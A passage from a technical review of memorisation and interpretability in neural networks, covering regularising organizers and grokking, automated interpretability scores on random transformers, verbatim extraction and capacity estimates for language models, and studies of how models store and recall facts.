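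Whether this is right depends on what counts as a training example. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Are UFOs Real?* with a 256 × 256 picture of a butterfly (65,536 pixels). If each pixel is an example, the network probably memorises very little, because most pixels have nearly the same colour as their neighbours. Leaving one such pixel out of training would hardly change the colour the network gives it, so its memorisation score would be close to zero.

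If the whole picture counts as the example, both the trained network and the evolved one have stored it, so storing it can't by itself explain why only one of them is disordered.

The reply is more convincing for large parts of a picture. Suppose researchers hid the left half of the skull during training. A network that had learned the symmetry could fill in most of the missing half, but one that draws each side separately probably couldn't. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) describes a similar failure with the absolute value function: most networks trained from scratch don't continue its pattern outside the range of their training data.

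In this sense the trained network memorises half of the skull. But this isn't pure memorisation, because there was a rule to learn, as in Bayat and colleagues' example of cows and camels. The stored content is hard to explain because training missed the symmetry, and a better network with the same outputs exists.

An older experiment gives the reply some further support. Woolley and Stanley (2011), whose work Kumar and colleagues cite, used evolution to reproduce Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, without people choosing the parents. This produced networks with more neurons and connections than the originals. Aiming at a fixed picture therefore seems to produce untidy networks even without gradient descent, though a bloated network doesn't necessarily memorise more.

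Kumar and colleagues proposed, but did not run, a more direct test in which one network is trained to draw two skulls, then four, eight and eventually trillions. If the disorder comes from having only one picture to learn from, the network should start to use a single representation of symmetry. If it comes from gradient descent, more skulls might only add more fragments.

The evidence from language models is only indirect. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 instead of 9 in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues took this as evidence that it used different procedures for different objects. GPT-4 answered correctly whatever the objects. It might have learned a single procedure for adding, or separate procedures that cover more cases, and its answers alone don't show which.

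### Training a network to be regular

If training causes the disorder, changing the training method should reduce it without any change to the data. Sheppard and colleagues tried this by adding a second network, called a unified factored organizer, that tries to compress the first network's activations and then rebuild them. The first network receives a penalty when the organizer fails:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert\hat r_k-r_k\rVert^2$$

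Here *r*ₖ is the list of one neuron's activations on *n* inputs, *r̂*ₖ is the organizer's reconstruction of it, *K* is the number of neurons, and λ sets the penalty's strength. In this version, the organizer must compress each neuron's pattern into two numbers, which is much easier if the pattern is regular. A second version compresses a whole layer's activations on one input at a time, which is more practical for large datasets.

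The first network could avoid the penalty by shrinking its activations, so the researchers rescale each pattern before the organizer receives it. The organizer could also learn to rebuild irregular patterns, and the penalty would then no longer push the first network to make them regular. The researchers therefore train the organizer only on the activations it already reconstructs best, such as the best quarter in one of the butterfly networks.

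On the butterfly, networks trained with an organizer had more symmetrical hidden patterns than an ordinary network trained on the same pixels. This shows that training a network to match every pixel doesn't force its hidden patterns to be disordered. However, the pictures differed slightly, because both networks trained with an organizer drew the butterfly's small body a little less well than the ordinary one. Results also varied with the random starting weights, and Sheppard and colleagues showed successful examples and judged them by eye.

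One of the networks contained many near-copies of the same regular pattern. Its individual neurons looked tidy, but what Kumar and colleagues call fracture includes duplicating the same function in many places.

Sheppard and colleagues then tested whether an organizer speeds up grokking, the delayed generalisation seen in modular addition. They trained small transformers on half of the 9,312 division problems on a clock with 97 hours, and counted the training steps each network needed to solve at least 99% of the other half. The table shows the results when the organizer compressed attention weights, which control how much a transformer draws on each part of its input. Each entry is the median of eight runs. All the networks also had weight decay.

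| Type of organizer | Compressing each connection across problems | Compressing each layer on one problem |
|---|---|---|
| None (weight decay alone) | 98,000 steps | 98,000 steps |
| Learns only from its best reconstructions | 8,000 steps (12.25 times faster) | 13,000 steps (7.5 times faster) |
| Learns from all its reconstructions | 38,000 steps (2.6 times faster) | 41,000 steps (2.4 times faster) |
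| Random, never trained | Only one run in eight succeeded | 33,000 steps (3 times faster) |

The organizer also worked when it compressed neurons instead of attention, but the speed-up was only two- to three-fold. These speed-ups are measured in training steps rather than computing time, and each step takes longer because there is a second network to train. The researchers chose the settings by trial and error.

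The random organizer in the last row had learned nothing about regular patterns, yet one version of it still made grokking three times faster. Some of the benefit may therefore come from forcing activations through any narrow bottleneck.

The experiment doesn't separate disorder from memorisation either. Sheppard and colleagues reasoned that memorised answers should be harder to compress, because the activations for one example have little in common with those for another. The organizer may work by penalising memorisation, much as weight decay does in Varma and colleagues' theory. If so, the same penalty could make a network more regular and also make it memorise less. Sheppard and colleagues didn't test whether people found the resulting transformers easier to understand.

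### What hidden differences do to later learning

Two networks that behave alike may behave differently after more training. Lehman and Stanley studied this through catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new damages what a network has already learned. They started with networks that fitted the same function, then trained them further on only some of its inputs. For instance, they might change the function's slope for positive values of *x*, change it back, and repeat this many times. They then measured how well each network still fitted the function for negative values.

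Networks with unified internals forgot substantially less than networks trained from scratch. This held for a hand-built network that computes the absolute value function and for networks from Picbreeder. Training a new network to copy the internals of a unified one also helped, which suggests that the representation itself reduced forgetting.

A unified network adapts well to changes that fit the regularity it represents, such as a new slope shared by both arms of the V, but a lopsided target or too large a jump in the slope can break the representation and cause forgetting. The tests used changes that suited the unified networks, so they don't show that such networks can learn any new target without forgetting.

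These results matter for opacity in the sense of being unable to predict what a model will do. Although both networks start with the same error, their internal organisation gives a researcher a reason to expect one to forget more than the other, which their outputs alone would not.

### Fewer connections at the same loss

Language models are too complicated to match output for output, but researchers can compare models that predict text equally well on average. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers and, after each training step, set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest, so each neuron was connected to only a few others.

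To measure readability, the researchers chose simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark, and removed as much of each model as they could without losing its ability to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary models with the same loss. Many neurons in the sparse circuits matched recognisable concepts and had few enough connections for a person to trace.

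At a given size, models with fewer non-zero weights were easier to read but predicted text less well. Making the models larger improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than current language models have.

The experiment suggests that much of the difficulty in reading an ordinary transformer comes from how training spreads a calculation over its weights. The comparison is looser than the one between the two skulls, because models with the same average loss can differ on individual texts and may have memorised different things. Gao and colleagues changed the number of connections and measured circuit size, so their results don't show whether memorised content affected circuit size.

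### High readability scores for random networks

Comparisons like these need a reliable measure of readability. Human judgement is slow and subjective, as the CoinRun ratings showed, so researchers often use automated scores. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested such scores on networks that had learned nothing.

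The study compared trained Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with versions of the same size whose weights were random. Some of these versions kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens, which are words or pieces of words) and had random weights everywhere else. In others, the embeddings were random too. The control was the trained model with random noise in place of its embeddings, with new noise every time a token appeared.

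They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Another language model wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it. The model then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in a set of texts activated the feature. A score of 0.5 means the model did no better than guessing, and 1 means it separated true cases from false ones perfectly.

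In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. The autoencoders often reconstructed the activations of the trained and random versions with similar accuracy.

A random network can produce readable features because it processes the same word consistently. If "the" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, it produces a recognisable pattern in the activations even after random weights have transformed those numbers. An autoencoder can find that pattern, and "activates on the word 'the'" accurately describes the resulting feature. The noise control removes this consistency, which may be why its scores fell to chance. Heap and colleagues left open whether random networks only preserve structure in the text or also amplify it.

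Heap and colleagues did separate the networks with another measure, entropy, which shows how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained model, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the features became more abstract. In the random models it generally stayed lower, because the features responded to one or a few tokens.

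A random network has not been trained on any examples, so it has neither memorised content nor learned general features. If it can score as well as a trained model, a high score isn't evidence that the trained model has learned general features. Two models could also get the same score even if one had learned far more.

Researchers using automated scores to test the diversity hypothesis on language models would therefore also need to score random versions of the models and check how abstract the features were. Otherwise, simple word detectors could hide a real difference between the models. The scores can still be useful. Earlier work on one-layer transformers found a clear gap between trained and random networks, and another study found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

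### Were the neurons readable all along?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread much of the evidence for opacity. One famous neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers took it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata argued that the neuron detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. It also responds to foxes and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes suppress it.

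He proposed that neurons often start with one concept and add related ones during training. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, one of his examples is a language neuron that responds to "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last might think the neuron mixed unrelated concepts.

Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using newer AI tools, he estimated that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons had one main meaning. In Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, he counted each neuron's positive and negative responses separately and estimated that roughly 90% of these "poles" had one main job. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

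A sample of 500 is large enough to estimate the GPT-2 XL figure to within about four percentage points, if the judgements are right. The larger uncertainty is over what counts as one main meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought the definition too loose and said that several of the examples still looked polysemantic. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warned that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different models and one counts neurons while the other counts poles. Cammarata called the audit preliminary and had not yet published the technical paper behind it.

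If the GPT-2 XL result holds up, it counts against the strongest claim about memorisation. The model's neurons looked unreadable in 2023, but by 2026 better tools had found that most of them seemed to have a meaning. Its weights hadn't changed, so it contained the same memorised content both times. Applying the same audit to a randomised copy of the model would help to show how much of that meaning the network had learned.

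Readable neurons also wouldn't make a whole network easy to understand. Every neuron can have a clear job while the network still carries out the same calculation in several unconnected places. Nanda worried that a description of a neuron may be correct but incomplete, since a neuron that detects pointed objects could play a quite different role when active together with others.

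## Measurements of how much language models memorise

Toy networks show how memorised content can affect a network's internals, but not how much of it a large language model contains. To estimate that amount, some researchers measure how much training text they can get a trained model to reproduce. Others measure how much information a network of a given size can store, which limits how much it could have memorised.

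### Verbatim extraction

The usual test is verbatim extraction. A researcher gives a model the start of a passage from its training data and checks whether the model continues it exactly. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable. Unlike Feldman's memorisation score, this test needs only the finished model and its training data.

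Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, trained on The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text. They asked the models for the next 50 tokens, or about 25 words. Their main sample included many passages repeated in the training data, because a random sample would have contained too few to study.

In that sample, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points. Passages with more copies or a longer prefix were easier to extract. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J reproduced 33% of the passages after a prefix of 50 tokens and 65% after 450.

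Carlini and colleagues tested whether larger models might just be better at predicting text by giving the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. From a random sample, they estimated that at least 1% of The Pile was extractable from GPT-J but not from GPT-2. An earlier attack on GPT-2 that used no prefixes from the training data found only 600 memorised examples.

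The amount memorised also depended on the training data. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters reproduced a smaller share of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. OPT's developers had removed duplicates from its training data, but that data also differed from The Pile in other ways, so Carlini and colleagues couldn't tell which difference explained the result.

### Why extraction miscounts

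Greedy decoding misses some memorised text. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Llama 1 13B the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Greedy decoding produced a slightly different version, so the passage did not count as memorised under the usual test. But when the model chose among likely tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, it had a 14% chance of producing the exact text, and at least a 36% chance of producing either that text or a very close variant.

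They then tested OLMo 2 32B, a recent model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages. Counting any passage the model had at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of generating, they could extract 1.42% of the passages word for word, and 2.57% when they allowed small differences.

Extraction tests can also overstate memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared training passages with similar passages that were not in the training data. OLMo 2 32B reproduced the next ten tokens for about 7.5% of the Wikipedia passages it was trained on and about 1.8% of the similar passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was text that is easy to predict.

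The same comparison can detect memorisation in passages that a model would almost never reproduce. For books and Llama 3.1 70B, a 50-token passage could count as memorised at a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷, because comparable unseen text was even less likely. No realistic number of attempts would extract a passage that unlikely, so a failed extraction is not evidence that a model has stored nothing about a text.

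### Capacity in bits per parameter

Researchers can measure a model's capacity without extracting anything from it. A model that assigns probability *p* to a text can encode it in −log₂ *p* bits, so the better it predicts the text, the fewer bits it needs.

*How much can language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's information about its training data into two parts. Generalisation is information about the process that produced the data, such as the rules of grammar, while unintended memorisation is information about the particular dataset. Suppose a passage takes 120 bits to encode using a model that knows only the general patterns, and 50 bits using the trained model. The difference of 70 bits is unintended memorisation.

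Nobody has a perfect model of the general patterns in English, but random strings have no patterns to learn, so any saving on them must come from memorisation. If a network trains on *n* random strings, each made of *L* tokens from a vocabulary of *V*, the amount it stores is

$$\text{bits stored}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[L\log_2 V+\log_2 p_\theta(x_i)\right]$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode a string without any memory of it. The second subtracts the number still needed with the trained network. For example, a string of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 takes 704 bits without any memory of it. If the trained network can encode the string in 100 bits, it has stored 604 bits about the string.

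As researchers add more strings to the training data, the total amount the network memorises rises until it reaches a ceiling, the network's capacity. Morris and colleagues estimated this capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. At that rate, a network with a million parameters could store about 5,100 of these strings completely. If it trained on 50,000, it could store an average of only 72 bits about each.

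When the researchers trained models on increasingly large datasets, the models memorised until their capacity was full. With still more data, unintended memorisation fell as the models began to generalise. A 2025 version of the paper's abstract called this change "grokking", but the abstract published at ICML in 2026 doesn't use the word. The toy networks of Henighan and colleagues made a similar switch, from storing examples to storing features.

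Other experiments give different capacities. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) trained models on synthetic facts of the form "the capital of the USA is Washington D.C." and found that they store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter is rounded to 8 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for another family of transformers, trained on random labels. These figures depend on what the network has to store and how it is trained, so none applies to all language models.

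### What GPT-J could have stored

GPT-J is a useful example because its size and the size of its training text are public. Multiplying its 6 billion parameters by each estimate gives the following.

| Source of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Total capacity | Share of The Pile's 825 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 2.7 GB | 0.33% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 1.5 GB | 0.18% |
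| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 0.6 GB | 0.07% |

The Pile contains about 6.5 billion passages of 50 tokens, based on the average of 127 characters per passage reported by Carlini and colleagues. Even the highest estimate of GPT-J's capacity allows only 3.3 bits per passage. GPT-J therefore can't have stored most of its training text verbatim, and neither can any model with a similar ratio of parameters to text.

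Most of GPT-J's parameters could still hold memorised content. If storing a passage takes 100 bits beyond what the general patterns supply, 216 million passages would fill the model's entire capacity, and that is only about 3% of The Pile. The 100-bit figure is a guess, but a plausible one, since a probability of 10⁻²⁷ corresponds to about 90 bits.

Under the same guess, the 1% of The Pile that Carlini and colleagues could extract would take up 30% of GPT-J's capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter, or 54% at 2 bits. The share could be lower, because many extractable passages are duplicates and a model needs to store each text only once. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that software licences were especially common among the memorised documents in a small OLMo model. But the share could be higher, because extraction misses much of what a model has memorised. The capacity estimates therefore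 neither support nor rule out the strongest claim, that most opaque parameters encode memorised examples. They also measure the amount of information stored, not the number of weights that hold it.

Thousands of documents mention that Washington is the capital of the USA, so by Feldman's score a model that learns this fact hasn't memorised any of them. But if Google DeepMind's argument about athletes is right, a network may recall such a fact through a lookup with no meaningful steps. Some of the content that is hardest to explain may therefore not count as memorised examples.

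### Overfitting when most text appears once

The generalisation gap is the most direct test of overfitting, but ordinary training curves can't show it in a model trained on most of its data only once. Training software calculates the loss on each batch of text before using that batch to update the weights, so on a first pass the training loss is already a loss on new text. To measure the gap, a researcher has to compare the model's loss on text from earlier in training with its loss on similar text it was not trained on.

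A model's capacity limits how much memorisation can contribute to this gap. At 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-J could store an average of 0.07 bits about each of The Pile's roughly 325 billion tokens. Language models typically need a few bits to encode a new token of ordinary text, so memorisation could lower the average training loss by only a few per cent. The gap could be larger only if memorising also made the model worse at predicting new text.

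The Wikipedia comparison on OLMo 2 32B tested exact recall and found a difference of about six percentage points between training passages and unseen ones. Such a test can detect differences that hardly affect the average loss. If the gap in average loss really is this small, overfitting can't explain much of the opacity of large language models, because they are opaque even though they do almost as well on new text as on their training data.

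Repetition increases memorisation, and many passages appear more than once in the training data even when developers train on each document only once. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports how often OLMo 3 reproduced the next 50 tokens of a passage.

| Copies of the passage in the training data | Passages tested | Attempts that reproduced it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 0.2% |
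| 2 to 9 | 703 | 0.9% |
| 10 or more | 211 | 2.8% |

Only 86 of the 1,000 passages appeared once, and with ten attempts per passage, the figure for single copies represents about two successes. Even these 86 passages may have had near-copies elsewhere in the data. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model theory, describes evidence that models can piece together a memorised text from several partly overlapping versions.

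The main experiment of the *Hubble* (2025) project showed that a model memorises the same texts less when they are part of a larger dataset, an effect called dilution. The project inserted chosen texts into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and trained each size on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

Developers can also prevent recitation directly. The *Apertus* (2025) project trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters using Goldfish loss, which skips selected tokens so that the model never learns to predict them. Some book passages appeared up to 128 times in the training data, but neither model reproduced them any better than unrelated passages.

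### Heavy repetition in small transformers

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, studied the effects of much more repetition. They invented a language with 60 words in six categories of ten. Each sentence has one word from each of categories A to E, in that order, and a word from category U at the beginning or end. The training data covered half of the 100,000 possible combinations of A to E words.

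Because the grammar is known, memorisation is easy to separate from generalisation. A model that has learned nothing needs 35.4 bits to encode a sentence, and one that has learned the grammar perfectly needs 20.9. Only memorisation can bring the average for training sentences below 20.9 bits. Even a model that had memorised the whole training set would need 19.9 bits, so memorisation can save at most one bit per sentence on average.

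Wang and colleagues trained three transformers for the equivalent of 128 passes through the data. Recording which combinations appeared in training takes about 100,000 bits, at one bit per combination. The table compares that figure with each network's capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter, using parameter counts estimated from the networks' dimensions.

| Network | Approximate parameters | Approximate capacity | Result of long training |
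|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 8 dimensions | 2,000 | 7,000 bits | Stayed close to 20.9 bits on both training and new sentences |
| 2 layers, 32 dimensions | 30,000 | 110,000 bits | Developed a moderate gap |
| 4 layers, 64 dimensions | 210,000 | 750,000 bits | Developed a large gap and became much worse at new sentences |

The results fit the idea that a network overfits repeated data when it has room to store them. In the largest network, most of the gap came from worse predictions for new sentences, because memorisation could improve predictions for the training sentences only slightly.

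Wang and colleagues also examined the internals of networks trained on a second invented language, in which any word from category M could come before any word from category N. They averaged the embeddings of all the M words and gave this average to the network as if it were a word. After two or three passes through the data, the largest network predicted an N word after the average, as it would after a typical M word. After about 4,000 passes, it gave N words a very low probability after the average, although it still mostly predicted them after real M words.

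A researcher looking for a region that represents category M would have found one early in training, but not at the end. This supports the idea that memorisation can destroy readable structure, and does so more directly than most of the evidence from language models. But these networks were tiny, had no weight decay and trained on the same 8,000 short strings thousands of times, whereas language models rarely see a passage that often.

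### When memorisation happens

Wang and colleagues found that early in training, all three networks in the sentence experiment improved equally on training and new sentences, and that memorisation became visible only later. They argued that this challenges the view that models generalise only once their capacity is full. Their result may be compatible with that of Morris and colleagues, who compared models trained on datasets of different sizes, while Wang and colleagues followed each model over time.

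In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found that the two develop in parallel in real language models. They studied the Pythia models, whose developers released snapshots throughout training. They counted a sequence as memorised if the finished model, given its first 32 tokens, could reproduce the next 32 exactly. They then compared memorised sequences with others that appeared a similar number of times in the training data.

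After 10,000 steps, less than a tenth of the way through training, the 1-billion-parameter model's top prediction was right for over 80% of the tokens in memorised sequences, nearly double the figure for other sequences. Its score on a test of basic grammar levelled off around the same time, but it may have continued learning more complex patterns for much longer.

Eichin and colleagues contradict earlier work on two points. Tirumala and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models memorise faster. The Pythia results don't support this, although both groups found that larger models forget less. Eichin and colleagues could predict, much earlier in training than Biderman and colleagues had reported in 2023, which sequences a model would end up memorising. At step 10,000, their predictions for the 1-billion-parameter model were about 91% accurate.

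Some of this early success probably reflects how predictable the sequences are. Within the first 1% of training, the model already predicted rare memorised sequences better than the comparison sequences. A sequence with at most five copies, spread evenly through the data, has at most a 5% chance of appearing that early. The model can't have memorised most of these sequences by then, so they must have been easier to predict or similar to other text it had seen.

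To examine why some sequences need many copies, Eichin and colleagues also estimated how each training update changed the model's loss on a memorised sequence. For sequences with more than five copies, updates from other text tended to undo the memorisation, so the model needed repeated copies to restore it. Those updates had little effect on memorised sequences with fewer copies. The estimates come from simulated updates and only 32 sequences per group.

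The Pythia models went through nothing like the cleanup seen in grokking. Later training mostly maintained and refined what they had already memorised.

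## Attempts to find, decode and remove memorised content in language models

Estimates of capacity don't show where a language model keeps its memorised content, or whether a person could make sense of it. Some researchers have tried to answer these questions by explaining, neuron by neuron, how a model recalls a chosen set of facts. Others try to remove memorised text from a model and see what else stops working. If memorised content is what makes networks opaque, the first approach should fail and the second should leave a model that is easier to interpret.

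### How Pythia recalls an athlete's sport

Google DeepMind's athlete study, which led to the argument that pure lookup has no readable steps, tried in detail to decode memorised facts. The team gave Pythia 2.8B prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", after one worked example about golf. They used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and kept only those for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. Some lucky guesses probably got through this filter.

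The model usually needs an athlete's full name to identify their sport. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that is no reason to think that someone called Michael Duncan did.

A transformer contains attention layers, which move information between tokens, and layers of ordinary neurons called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). The team replaced the outputs of different parts with averages to see which parts were necessary for the task. In the first two layers, attention gathers the pieces of the name at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the combined name into a representation that includes the sport. Much later, a few attention heads, mainly one in layer 16, carry the sport to the output.

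This reduced the problem from a whole language model to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons, with some loss of accuracy. Replacing the final stage with a simple formula taken from the model's own weights lowered accuracy from 100% to 98%. When the team also removed attention from layer 2 onwards and read the sport straight after layer 6, accuracy fell to 85%.

The result of the lookup was fairly easy to read, since by layer 6 a weighted sum of the activations was enough to tell which sport an athlete played. The sum worked nearly as well when the prompt contained only the athlete's name, so the model seems to look up the sport whether or not anyone asks about it.

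### Two hypotheses about the lookup

Explaining how the five layers find the sport was much harder. Google DeepMind first considered whether each neuron recognises full names in a single step. A neuron that calculates ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1) outputs 1 when both parts of the name are present and 0 when only one is. Using one such neuron per athlete would be wasteful, so under this hypothesis each neuron responds to many athletes. A neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to Tim Jordan, but other neurons would cover different sets of athletes, so the mistakes would average out.

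The alternative hypothesis was that the early layers scramble each name into a code, as a hash function does, and the later layers look up that code. The team tested the predictions of each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | The five layers work independently of each other | Cutting the connections between layers did significant damage, especially those from layer 2 |
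| Single step | The same neurons matter for every fact about an athlete | For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not those that mattered for another |
| Single step | The neurons that pass on the sport also combine the two names | Typically only about 23% of the combining happened in those neurons |
| Scrambling first | Nobody can read the sport from the early layers | Accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers, from about 50% before the first of them (guessing would give 33%) |
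| Scrambling first | Early layers treat athletes and unknown names alike | The layers produced larger outputs for athletes |
| Scrambling first | Early layers break the resemblance between names that share a part | They did so, and more than layers with shuffled weights |

The 23% figure comes from a measure of how far a neuron responds to a full name rather than to its parts:

$$\text{excess}=E_{\text{both}}-E_{\text{first only}}-E_{\text{last only}}+E_{\text{neither}}$$

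Each *E* is an average activation. Suppose a neuron averages 5 for Michael Jordan, 2 for other Michaels, 1.5 for other Jordans and 1 for everyone else. Its excess is 5 − 2 − 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. A neuron that only adds up contributions from the two names has an excess of zero. The team measured the excess before and after each neuron applied its nonlinear function, because a neuron can also pass on a combination made by an earlier layer.

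The single-step hypothesis failed all its tests. The strong version of the scrambling hypothesis failed too. A weaker version, in which the early layers scramble names and also add some information about the sport, fits the results, but the team found it extremely hard to falsify.

They did find one fairly readable neuron in the middle of the lookup. This neuron, in layer 5, responded more strongly to a baseball player than to another athlete about 89% of the time. Fixing it at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. On Wikipedia text, however, it also responded to the word "External" in "External Links".

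The team concluded that they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup, but readable steps may still exist. There were more than 30 neurons for every athlete, so 1,500 facts may have been too few to distinguish between many possible explanations. The study is also better evidence about how models look up facts than about how they memorise individual training examples, because a famous athlete's sport probably appears in many training documents.

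### Layers built to store facts

Researchers at Stanford tried the reverse, building layers that store facts instead of decoding trained ones. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) treat a fact as a key, such as "France", paired with a value, such as "Paris", each represented by a list of numbers. A layer *g* stores the fact if its output for the key *k*ᵢ matches the right value *v*_{f(i)} better than any other value *v*ⱼ:

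$$g(k_i)\cdot v_{f(i)}>g(k_i)\cdot v_j$$

The constructed layer turns each key into a short code, then expands it into something close to the right value. The code can be short because multiplying a set of points by a random matrix usually keeps them distinguishable, even in far fewer dimensions. The number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of facts, so going from a thousand facts to a million doubles it. These layers needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than an earlier construction, and their size grew with the number of facts at the same rate as trained layers did.

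In the blog post *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues had to change a transformer to get it to use a fact-storing layer. They removed the connections that let information bypass the layer, and fixed some attention weights so that the transformer couldn't store the facts there instead. A one-layer transformer then recalled over 99% of the facts. In a related test with trained fact-storing layers, they replaced one layer with another that held different facts. The transformer immediately gave the new facts, and its loss on unrelated tokens rose by only about 3%.

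A later construction is simple enough to write in one line. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, use

$$\operatorname{MLP}(x)=B\,(Ax\odot Gx)$$

where *A* and *G* are random matrices, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and *B* is a sum with one term for each fact. If the keys and values point evenly in all directions, the right value's score beats every wrong one by at least

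$$1-C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}}$$

Here *F* is the number of facts, *m* the number of neurons, *d* the length of each key and *C* a constant. The 1 comes from the fact in question, and the second term is interference from all the other facts. Quadrupling the number of neurons halves the interference. The lead must be well above zero because attention delivers a slightly inaccurate version of the key.

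The hidden neurons in this layer are random mixtures, and nobody could say what any one of them detects. But anyone with the list of facts could delete a fact by subtracting its term from *B*. The way a network stores memorised content can therefore be understandable even when its individual neurons have no meaning.

A construction that matches the efficiency of trained layers may still work by a different mechanism. Garcia and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, any MLP layer can be rewritten exactly as a memory of its examples. But the proof also covers layers that have learned a general rule, so researchers can't use the rewriting to tell whether a layer has memorised its examples or learned a rule.

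### Sorting weights by curvature

Researchers can remove memorised content without explaining it if they can tell it apart from everything else in the model. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to do this using loss curvature in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Loss curvature measures how sharply a model's error changes when its weights move in a given direction (a pattern of changes to many weights at once).

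Earlier studies had found high curvature around individual memorised examples, presumably because a small change to the weights can spoil exact recall. Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire instead looked for memorised content in the directions with low curvature. This does not contradict the earlier findings, because they averaged the curvature over many examples.

Memorised directions are sharp for one example but flat on average. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages, and each has a curvature of 100 along its own direction and 0 along the others' directions. Averaged over all the passages, the curvature along each of these directions is only 100/1,000 = 0.1. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of just 1 for any one passage, but every passage uses it, so its average is also 1.

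Calculating the full curvature of a large model is impractical, because it involves every pair of weights. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation known as K-FAC. For each MLP weight matrix *W* they studied, they ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model and recorded two things: the activations *a* entering the matrix, and the gradients *g* at its output, which show how the loss would respond to small changes there. They averaged these into two matrices:

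$$A=\mathbb E[aa^{\top}],\qquad G=\mathbb E[gg^{\top}]$$

The main directions of *A*, written *v*ⱼ, are the patterns that enter the matrix most strongly, with strengths μⱼ. The main directions of *G*, written *u*ᵢ, are the output patterns that affect the loss most, with strengths λᵢ. Pairing them splits the weight matrix into components, each of which reads one input pattern and writes one output pattern:

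$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^{\top},\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^{\top}Wv_j$$

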